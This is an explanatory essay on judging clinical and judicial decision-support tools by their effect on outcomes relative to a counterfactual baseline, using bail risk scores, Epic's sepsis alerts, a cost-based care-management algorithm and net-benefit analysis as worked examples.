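# Judging decision-support tools by what would have happened without them

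## What decides whether a decision-support tool works

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges read risk scores before they set bail, nurses receive alerts about patients who may be getting worse, and caseworkers see ratings of the families they work with. Developers build most of these tools by training a model on past records to predict one recorded quantity, called the training target. The target might be rearrest in court records or death within 90 days in hospital records. Developers then test the model by comparing its predictions with the outcomes in records that were not used in training.

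In medicine, the usual measure of a model's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A hospital or court that pays for a tool wants fewer deaths, or fewer people needlessly in jail, than it would have had without the tool. The counterfactual baseline is the set of outcomes that the same cases would have had under the old way of deciding, and an AUROC does not take it into account.

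### From data to outcome

In bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, several steps separate a risk tool's scores from the outcome. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed their own trial of the tool in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. At a first hearing, the judge can release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to compute separate scores for the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. A judge who sees the recommendation weighs it before deciding.

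Even the decision does not settle what happens next. Some people pay the cash and go home, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked for a hold. The outcome comes last: the person returns to court or fails to, and commits a new crime or does not. Written out, the chain is

data → score → advice shown → human decision → action → outcome

Accuracy measures test the score, but the buyer cares about the outcome, which comes four steps later, and an accurate score can fail to improve it. The Dane County judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in about 75% when the judge did. On balance, showing the recommendation moved about six decisions in a hundred towards it, and the tool could do good or harm only through the decisions it changed.

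Researchers in health informatics call a version of this sequence the information value chain. Each stage depends on the one before, and *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* points out that completing one stage never guarantees the next. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026) give a hypothetical case from intensive care in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*. An alert predicts, with near-perfect accuracy, that a patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The staff examine the patient, who looks well. They already take vital signs every hour and have no clinical reason to step up breathing support yet, so even if the prediction is right, there is nothing for them to do in response.

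Whether a tool works also depends on where a hospital places it in its routine. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) discuss models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Confirming the disease requires an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much. If the hospital runs the model only on patients for whom a doctor has already ordered an echocardiogram, it may avoid some unnecessary scans, but it will miss all the patients whose doctors didn't suspect the disease. To find them, it would have to run the model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram. Joshi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat the tool as an intervention, much like a treatment, and measure how its use affects patients.

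### Notation for decisions and outcomes

Ben-Michael and colleagues use four symbols that make the question exact. Each describes a single case, and each takes the value 0 or 1.

- Z is 1 if the decision-maker sees the tool's advice and 0 if not.
- A is the recommendation. In the bail example, 1 means cash bail and 0 means signature bond.
- D is the human decision, on the same coding. D(1) is the decision the person would make with the advice in view, and D(0) the decision the person would make without it.
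- Y is the outcome, with 1 for the bad result, such as a new crime. Y(d) is the outcome the case would have if decision d were taken, so each case has two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1).

We observe only the potential outcome for the decision actually taken, but whether that decision was a mistake can depend on the other one. A false positive is a decision of 1 when Y(0) = 0, meaning the judge requires cash bail from someone who would not have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. A false negative is a decision of 0 when Y(0) = 1, meaning the judge releases someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime. The same definitions apply to the tool's errors, with A in place of D. We cannot observe Y(0) for anyone given cash bail. This is the selective labels problem, and it is a serious obstacle to counting false positives.

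The symbols also separate three kinds of decision: D(0) is the human's decision alone, D(1) is the human's decision with the AI's advice, and A is the AI's advice carried out directly. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) criticises the common habit of designing and analysing recommendations as if someone implemented them directly, which amounts to evaluating A when the decisions actually made are D(1).

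What the buyer wants to know is the average of Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)), the outcome with the advice minus the outcome without it. A little algebra shows where that difference can come from. Any case's outcome equals Y(0) + D × (Y(1) − Y(0)), since the second term vanishes when D is 0 and turns Y(0) into Y(1) when D is 1. Substituting D(1) and D(0) and subtracting gives

average effect of showing the advice = average of [D(1) − D(0)] × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

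The first bracket is zero when the person would have made the same decision without the tool, and the second is zero when the decision makes no difference to the outcome. A case therefore contributes to the tool's effect only if the advice changes the decision and the changed decision changes the outcome. The recommendation A does not appear in the formula, so its accuracy can matter only through D(1). Decision theorists reach the same conclusion by considering the value of information. *The medium, the message and the measure* defines this as the expected utility of the course taken because of the information minus the expected utility of carrying on as before, which is zero if nothing changes.

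### Two alerts on one ward

In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without a decision-support tool, the staff recognise 80 of them early and the other 20 too late to treat early. Suppose that one death is prevented for every five septic patients treated early rather than late.

The hospital tries two alerts. The first flags 80 of the 100 septic patients and raises only 10 false alarms, but they are the same 80 the staff had already spotted. The second flags just 40 septic patients and raises 100 false alarms, but 15 of those 40 are among the 20 the staff would have missed.

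| | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged, of 100 | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 10 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 89% | 29% |
| Flagged patients the staff would have missed | 0 | 15 |
| Deaths prevented | 0 | 3 |

The first alert is much more accurate by any ordinary measure, but it prevents no deaths, because D(1) equals D(0) for every patient. The second changes the decision for 15 patients, which prevents three deaths. It also leads staff to make a hundred needless bedside checks, and the gain would shrink if they began treating patients who did not need treatment, or grew so tired of the alert that they ignored it.

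Real alerts can resemble the first one. Isenegger (2026), in *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?*, describes a University of Michigan team's 2021 check of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert inside records software that many US hospitals use. Among more than 27,000 patients, the alert fired in 18% of hospitalisations, missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and identified only 7% additional cases. A later analysis by the same group suggested that some of the model's apparent accuracy came from variables such as test orders and medication patterns, which already reflected a clinician's suspicion. Epic has since updated the model.

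### Confounding and randomisation

Suppose the hospital switches on the second alert in January and deaths from sepsis fall by June. The alert may be the reason, but the hospital probably trained its staff on sepsis at the same time. It may also have hired more nurses, or people may have worked more carefully because they knew someone was watching the figures. Each is a possible source of confounding, which is a difference between the compared groups, other than the tool, that also affects the outcome. Comparing wards that have the alert with wards that don't has the same problem if the better-staffed wards got it first.

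Random assignment deals with this by setting Z with something like a coin toss. In Dane County, chance decided whether the judge received the assessment at each hearing. The toss is unrelated to how dangerous a defendant is, how lenient the judge feels or what the tool recommends, so cases with Z = 1 and Z = 0 have, on average, the same mix of potential decisions and potential outcomes.

In cases with Z = 1, an evaluator observes Y(D(1)). Because chance picked these cases, their average outcome is an unbiased estimate of the average if the judge had seen the advice in every case. Likewise, the cases with Z = 0 give an unbiased estimate of the average Y(D(0)), the counterfactual baseline. Subtracting the second average from the first estimates the effect of showing the advice, and the evaluator doesn't need to know what else influences the outcome. Without random assignment, the evaluator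 has to assume that the two groups are alike after adjusting for recorded differences, and an unrecorded difference can make that assumption false.

Even with randomisation, the groups in a small trial may differ by luck. The formula for the average effect of showing the advice also requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this could fail if, for example, a judge tells the defendant about the recommendation and the defendant behaves differently as a result.

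### Has adoption outrun the evidence?

Few tools have gone through such a test. In April 2026 Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto, who both build clinical AI, published a commentary in *Nature Medicine* asking whether AI is improving healthcare, and concluded that in many cases nobody knows. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that most published work measures how algorithms perform on past or tightly controlled data, and that research funding may favour novelty and performance figures over the study of clinical impact. They want more randomised trials and other prospective studies that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and continued monitoring once a tool is in use. They are not asking hospitals to stop using AI, and ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that Wiens sees great promise in it.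 The same report describes a 2025 study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which found that about 65% of US hospitals had adopted AI-assisted predictive tools and that only two-thirds of those had checked the tools' accuracy, let alone their effect on patients.

Later counts support the complaint. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The study could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. A device without a trial may still be useful, but the buyer has to guess whether it is. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) found nine eligible studies of AI tools in live use in general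 adult medicine. Care processes improved fairly consistently; for example, patients received antibiotics sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of the four were not randomised, so confounding could explain their results.

The complaint does not fit every kind of tool. Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, points to 44 randomised trials of AI assistance in colonoscopy, which together show that doctors find more precancerous polyps with it, and yet the assistance has not become standard practice. There the evidence has outrun adoption. (Finding a polyp is itself an intermediate step, and the hoped-for outcome is less cancer.)

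Others would question whether each tool needs a trial that follows patients through to their health outcomes. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* notes that such trials need large samples and long follow-up, and that developers have often changed the technology before the results come in. For medical tests, public agencies already use an alternative called "linked evidence". If one set of studies shows how many more cases a test finds, and another shows how much treatment helps such cases, an evaluator can combine them to estimate the test's benefit. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, examined the guidance of seven agencies that assess tests in detail. All seven preferred direct evidence of a test's effect on patient outcomes. When that is lacking, four of them,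 in Britain, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands, use linked evidence, whereas the German agency may commission new research.

All seven agencies also agree that accuracy alone is insufficient, and the ward example shows why. A careless evaluator would take the first alert's 80 correct flags, apply the one-in-five benefit of early treatment and credit the alert with preventing 16 deaths. The alert actually prevented none, and the calculation goes wrong at the middle link because it counts patients whom the staff were already treating. To guard against this error, the Australian guidance calls for a separate search for evidence on each change in patient management that the test is supposed to cause. An evaluator who followed it would ask how many of the 80 patients were treated sooner because of the alert.

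The two camps are closer than they first appear, and accuracy combined with known treatment effects can be enough under the right conditions. They disagree mostly about whether the middle link can come from studies done elsewhere. That link depends on the staff as well as the software, so results from elsewhere are hard to apply. On a ward where the staff recognised only 50 of those 80 patients unaided, the first alert, with the same accuracy, could bring 30 people earlier treatment and prevent six deaths.

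## How a tool's training target departs from the goal it stands for

Both alerts in the ward example at least predicted the condition that the hospital wanted to treat. Developers often can't train a model to predict what people care about, because the records don't contain it. Hospitals record bills but not how much a patient would gain from extra care, and courts record arrests but not how dangerous a defendant is. So a developer picks a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, and makes it the training target. The model may then predict the proxy very well without helping the people who act on its scores get closer to the goal.

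### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. Health systems treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

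Cost is a natural choice because sick people use more care and insurers record every bill. But spending also depends on whether a person can get to a doctor, and Obermeyer and colleagues trace the tool's bias to unequal access. In their data, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency department visits.

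The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Companies usually keep such algorithms private, so outsiders can only guess why a disparity arises. This team had the scores, the data that went into them and the patients' later health, so it could compare the number of chronic illnesses in Black and White patients with the same score. If a score meant the same level of need for everyone, the numbers would match. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic identification for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8.

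To see what this did to enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without the gap. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

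That figure comes from a hypothetical rearrangement of patients. The team also trained a new model on patients' biological data instead of insurance claims, and PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that this cut the bias by 84%. The number of chronic conditions left unaccounted for among Black patients fell from nearly 50,000 to fewer than 8,000.

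Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of the study's authors, later argued in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that training on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. For example, an auditor who checked the care-management tool's scores against cost would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The auditor would have found the bias only by comparing the scores with a measure of health that the developer did not use.

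A count of chronic illnesses is a better label, but it is still a proxy. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and doctors can diagnose only the patients who come to see them. If poor access kept some Black patients away, the count probably missed some of their illnesses, and the true gap was larger than 26.3%.

### Alerts that repeat what staff already know

A model can have a sensible target and still give its users no new information. Epic's first sepsis model gave them little, perhaps partly because its inputs included antibiotics. Epic released that model in 2018 and a successor in 2022, so the early studies describe an old product, but they are still good examples of how to test such a tool.

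In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and the rest of the Michigan team reported an AUROC of 0.63 for that version, well below the developer's figure. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the team attributed the difference to the label. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

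The study's figures also give a rough count of the cases in which an alert might have changed the treatment. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 843 of them with sepsis, but doctors gave antibiotics in time anyway in 660 of those 843. (The alert can't have prompted them, because the study left out hospitalisations in which it could have fired.) That leaves 183 cases, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged.

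Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each one they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show whether organs are getting enough oxygen).

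| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the earliest scores, the model performed no better than chance. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, doctors had placed one of those orders before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. Even a test that stopped at the onset of sepsis therefore counted as successes many predictions that came too late to inform anyone.

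Some of the fall occurs because less data is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and the patient's history. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, which is consistent with it relying on what doctors were doing, but the comparison can't separate the two causes exactly.

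The second version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new model to its own records. The AUROC was 0.82–0.92, and it fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when the analysis was limited to scores from before the doctors' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When the model was right, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

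In that study the alerts were live, so they may have influenced the orders. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the new version silently over 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, the AUROC was 0.89, and it held up on scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. It dropped to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactate order, so the model may still rely partly on signs that doctors are starting to worry.

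The complaint that Epic's alert only repeats what doctors know is therefore much weaker, but the complaint about labels still holds. Under Sepsis-3 as these studies apply it, patients count as septic only if doctors eventually ordered a culture and antibiotics. This excludes patients whom nobody ever treated, who are the people an alert could help most.

The label's timing is doubtful too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before sepsis onset under the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset two hours ahead would therefore give its warning five hours after the average time they chose. A doctor on a busy ward might be slower to suspect sepsis than someone filling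 in a survey about it, so the real gap could be smaller.

Neither evaluation of the new version set out to measure whether fewer patients died.

### High risk and large benefit

Even if a label accurately records the harm, the model predicts it perfectly and the staff have no information that the model lacks, treating the patient with the highest score can still be the wrong choice. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients. Treatment would cut patient A's risk of death from 80% to 78%, and patient B's from 30% to 10%. Patient B would benefit more, even though patient A has the higher risk score.

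| | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Reduction | Expected deaths among the two if this patient gets the slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 1.08 |
| Patient B | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.90 |

A hospital that ranks its patients by risk treats A. Over 100 such pairs, it would prevent two deaths, when treating B would have prevented 20. A more accurate score wouldn't help, because this one already predicts risk perfectly. A noisier score would prevent more deaths, because it would sometimes rank B first by chance.

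As before, D = 1 means treatment and Y = 1 means death. A risk score estimates the average of Y(0), the outcome without treatment. The benefit of treatment is the average of Y(0) − Y(1), and the score contains no information about Y(1), the outcome with treatment.

The two rankings agree when benefit rises with risk. If the treatment removed a quarter of everyone's risk, A would gain 20 points and B only 7.5, and ranking by risk would be right. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes depend on a similar assumption. Finding the patients who would benefit most is a hard causal problem, so health systems instead predict which patients have the greatest needs and assume that they will benefit the most. That assumption could be wrong if the sickest patients are beyond the programme's help, or already see so many doctors that another nurse adds little. The rise from 17.7%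 to 46.5% is a finding about who was ill, and the study does not establish how much those patients would have gained from a place in the programme.

Developers don't train models to predict benefit because no record contains it, since each patient's record shows only one of the two potential outcomes. Estimating benefit usually takes a randomised trial of the treatment, large enough to compare treated and untreated patients of many different kinds. A small trial gives poor estimates for each kind of patient, so a hospital might reasonably keep a precise risk score if it has grounds to think that benefit roughly follows risk. It would also need to check how the patients in the records were treated. If doctors had always treated patients like B, the records would show such patients dying 10% of the time, and a model trained on them would rate B as even safer than B is without treatment.

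Some people would still give A the slot because they believe the worst-off patient should come first. That is a respectable view about fairness, but a hospital should adopt it openly, not follow it by default because risk was the easiest thing to predict.

### Pressure on the measure

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tended to break down once governments relied on them to control the economy. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader idea that a measure loses its value when people make it a target. This can happen in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to cheat.

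Selection alone can make a training target depart from the goal it stands for. If a programme ranks thousands of patients by cost and takes the top 3%, it will select many very ill people, but also some moderately ill people whose care happens to be expensive. A high cut-off favours patients whose costs are raised by something besides illness, so those above it are, on average, less ill than their costs suggest. The effect weakens as the programme takes more patients and the cut-off falls.

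Training a model can also distort a measure, because the procedure keeps whatever improves the predictions. Kamran and colleagues warn that including data from after treatment starts may encourage a model to rely on inputs that reveal clinicians' suspicions. Among models that use only vital signs, a higher AUROC probably means better early warning. But when the inputs include antibiotic orders, a developer can raise the AUROC without the model warning anyone sooner.

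A tool's training target can also depart from its goal because of how people behave. US hospitals report on a sepsis quality measure called SEP-1, and Kamran and colleagues note that this gives them a reason to treat early. Patients may well benefit, but if doctors start treatment sooner, a prediction of when sepsis will begin is less useful because more patients are already on antibiotics by then.

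A campaign against sepsis can also distort the death rate that people use to judge it. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model. They caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis may have found more mild cases. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die one year. The next year, staff record 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, and another 50 with milder illness, of whom one dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the hospital has saved no more lives.

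Vendors and hospitals also choose which accuracy figure to quote. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same predictions from Epic's second version in two ways, over 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The usual method takes one score per patient, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for those with sepsis and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. But the method leaves out false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay, and it relies on the time of sepsis onset, which ward staff don't know in advance.

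The researchers then checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Their hospitals had not tuned the model to local records. Wong and colleagues (2026) studied hospitals that had, and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged each prediction over a 12-hour window. Even so, a vendor that competes on AUROC has a reason to quote the per-patient figure.

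### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that faults of this kind are common to the whole approach. They coined the term "predictive optimization" for making decisions with rules that developers have fitted only to predict some future outcome as accurately as possible. Policymakers deciding who gets a place in a programme normally have to argue over several goals and then defend the compromise. Predictive optimization appeals to them because, if the best rule is whichever one predicts best, the argument seems to be settled and they can cite the rule's accuracy as the justification.

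The four examined eight prominent applications and concluded that the same objections applied to every one. Among the objections are that the target fits the goal poorly, that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision, and that people tend to change their behaviour in response to the rule. They also argue that developers can't easily fix these problems through better design. They would therefore place the burden on the developer to prove that a tool does no harm.

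Developers have fixed some of these problems through better design. A new label removed most of the measured bias in the care-management tool, and Epic's second model passed the test that its first one failed. These fixes count against any claim that the approach is hopeless. But both the new label and the new model still predict who is ill, so they don't address the gap between a patient's risk and how much that patient would benefit from help.

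A second reply concerns the remedy. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) share the worry that predictive algorithms can entrench inequity, but they argue that popular formal fairness constraints often make things worse for people in marginalised groups, and can leave every group worse off. They favour a broader effort to make the decisions themselves more equitable. On that view, a critic of the care-management tool should care about which patients end up with a nurse, and an algorithm with a well-chosen target might improve on the doctors' unaided choices. Doctors also use proxies, and one who picks patients from memory may think first of those who come in most often, which would repeat the bias in the cost data.

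Kusner and Loftus take a middle position in a 2020 comment, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They want developers to keep using algorithms but to move from pure prediction to causal models, which represent how the data arose and how an intervention would change the result. But they also think some problems should not be handled by an algorithm at all, such as predictive policing, where a more accurate model would leave many of the ethical concerns unchanged.

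Decision-support tools only advise, so a doctor or judge can weigh the goals that the training target leaves out, which a fixed rule cannot do. The care-management tool worked partly in this way. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, but for those above the 55th it sent the score to the patient's own doctor and asked whether the programme would help. The doctor could then correct the score, but the hospital did not ask this question, based on the score, about sick patients whom the tool had placed below the 55th percentile.

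These replies weaken the claim that redesign rarely works more than they weaken the demand that developers carry the burden of proof. Both repairs came after the tools were in wide use. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were already applying tools like the care-management algorithm to about 200 million Americans a year when Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias, and hundreds of hospitals had Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan team published its check. In each case, outside researchers had to get the records and test the tool against something other than its own target. A buyer could have asked the developer to do that before the tool scored any patients.

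## Choosing what the tool is compared with

A buyer who asks for more than an accuracy figure usually wants to know whether the tool helps. No one can answer that until the buyer specifies five things: the process the tool is compared with, the population, the outcome, the time horizon, and the loss ratio, which is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Evaluators with the same data can disagree about a tool because they chose one of these differently.

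Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, found that experiments on predicting reoffending defined the task in several ways. In a common version, participants predict whether a person will be rearrested within two years. Some studies count only arrests for violent crime, some set no time limit, and others have participants estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss a court date before trial. A tool could help judges predict missed court dates without helping them predict violent crime.

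The population includes both the cases and the people who decide them. Some experiments covered by the same survey used invented tasks, such as predicting what food an alien would like. Researchers can control such tasks closely and members of the public can do them, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

The time horizon can change the baseline. Suppose nurses become worse at spotting sepsis unaided after two years with a sepsis alert. If the hospital then turns the alert off for a week, the nurses will do badly and the alert will look valuable. But if the hospital had never bought the alert, its nurses would have kept their old skills, and how well they would have done with those skills is the baseline for judging the decision to buy.

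### Rivals for a sepsis alert

A tool should be compared with whatever the buyer would otherwise do. If a hospital has no tool, comparing a new alert with unaided staff shows whether the alert improves on their judgement. Many hospitals already use a checklist or an early-warning score that nurses work out from pulse, temperature and other vital signs. If such a hospital compares the alert with unaided staff, it will credit the alert with gains that the checklist or score already provides. It should instead compare the alert with staff who use the checklist or score, to learn whether the alert should replace it.

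Comparing the tool with automatically following its alerts shows whether human review adds anything. Comparing it with a simple rule, such as checking every patient with a fever, shows whether the hospital needs a trained model at all. Comparing it with checking everyone or checking no one shows whether choosing between patients is worthwhile. If checks are cheap enough and sepsis is common enough, the hospital could check everyone.

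The invented ward from earlier, with 100 septic patients among 1,000, can illustrate all of these alternatives. Suppose the unaided staff check the 80 septic patients they recognise and 60 patients without sepsis. The second alert finds 15 more septic patients and causes 100 more needless checks. The fever rule picks out 70 septic patients and 200 others.

To compare these processes, an evaluator has to put found cases and needless checks on one scale. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, does this with a quantity called net benefit:

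net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold probability, the risk at which a clinician would be indifferent between checking a patient and leaving them alone. At that risk, a check has a chance p of finding a case and a chance 1 − p of being needless. If finding a case counts as +1 and a needless check as −w, the expected benefit and harm are equal when p = (1 − p) × w, so the loss ratio, w, is p ÷ (1 − p). A hospital willing to make 20 needless checks to find one more septic patient has a loss ratio of 1/20 and a threshold of about 4.8%. If it would accept only five, the ratio is 1/5 and the threshold is about 17%.

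The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients. For example, the net benefit for staff with the second alert and a loss ratio of 1/20 is 95 − 160 ÷ 20 = 87.

| Process | Septic patients checked | Needless checks | Net benefit, ratio 1/20 | Net benefit, ratio 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everyone | 100 | 900 | 55 | −80 |
| Fever rule | 70 | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| First alert, followed automatically | 80 | 10 | 79.5 | 78 |
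| Second alert, followed automatically | 40 | 100 | 35 | 20 |
| Staff alone | 80 | 60 | 77 | 68 |
| Staff with the second alert | 95 | 160 | 87 | 63 |

Giving staff the second alert is the best option at a loss ratio of 1/20, but worse than giving them no alert at 1/5. The two options are equally good at 15/100, so the alert is worth having only if the hospital would accept about seven needless checks for each extra septic patient found. More data on the alert's accuracy would not settle this, because the disagreement is about values.

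The first alert also looks different here. It was useless as advice, but as a replacement for the staff's judgement it would find the same 80 patients with 50 fewer needless checks. (Few hospitals would hand over the decision on that basis, but the comparison at least tells them that their staff are checking too many people.)

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that readers with different values can each find the threshold that suits them. When a model gives probabilities, each threshold is also the cut-off for acting. The standard plot compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one, but leaves out what the staff would have done. The first alert would therefore score highly even if the hospital used it only as advice. An evaluator can add the staff's decisions as another line when the records show who was ill. The formula also gives every true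 positive the same weight, which is a poor assumption if some patients gain much more from treatment than others.

### Beating both the human and the machine

A hospital that has given its staff an alert could go back to staff alone or, in principle, follow the alert automatically. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that if either alternative is available, the joint workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both. They require its average gain over the human alone and its average gain over the AI alone each to exceed a margin the buyer sets in advance, which may be zero. On the ward, staff with the second alert pass at a loss ratio of 1/20, with 87 against 77 and 35. At 1/5 they fail, because staff alone do better.

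To see whether this second comparison matters in practice, Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, a skin cancer. The studies gave six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician judging one case. They scored each judgement by 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. A clinician who says 70% scores 0.91 if the disease is present and 0.51 if it is absent.

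| Setting | Reads | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

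In every setting, assisted clinicians did better than unaided ones but worse than the model, so none of the six workflows passed. The gains over unaided clinicians in the two X-ray settings with patient history are small enough to be due to chance. The shortfalls against the model are all at least 1.9 times their standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

The scoring rule may favour the machine. It penalises a radiologist who says 95% when 75% would be accurate, even if the patient would get the same treatment either way. It averages losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, whereas clinicians in practice consider a narrower range. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, so their earlier readings may have influenced later ones. And these were reading studies, in which no patient's care depended on the answer.

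CentaurEval, a coding benchmark designed for collaboration between people and AI, gave the opposite result. The AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, the human alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. A joint workflow can therefore beat both alternatives by a wide margin, though these were tasks that the agent could hardly ever finish by itself. A better agent could change the ranking, so a buyer would need to repeat the comparison after a major upgrade.

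The two-comparison test assumes that the buyer is free to choose either alternative. A court may not be allowed to let a risk score set bail without a judge. If so, the fact that a judge using the score does worse than the score alone is no reason to withdraw it, because the judge with the score may still be the best process the law allows. The second comparison is still useful to such a court because it shows how much good advice judges are not using.

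### Deciding which cases to replay

Once an organisation has adopted a joint workflow, it sees only that workflow's results. To learn what the human or the AI would have done alone, it has to pay an expert to redo the task unaided or run the model on its own. Khosravi and Huo worked out how to spend a fixed budget for these reruns.

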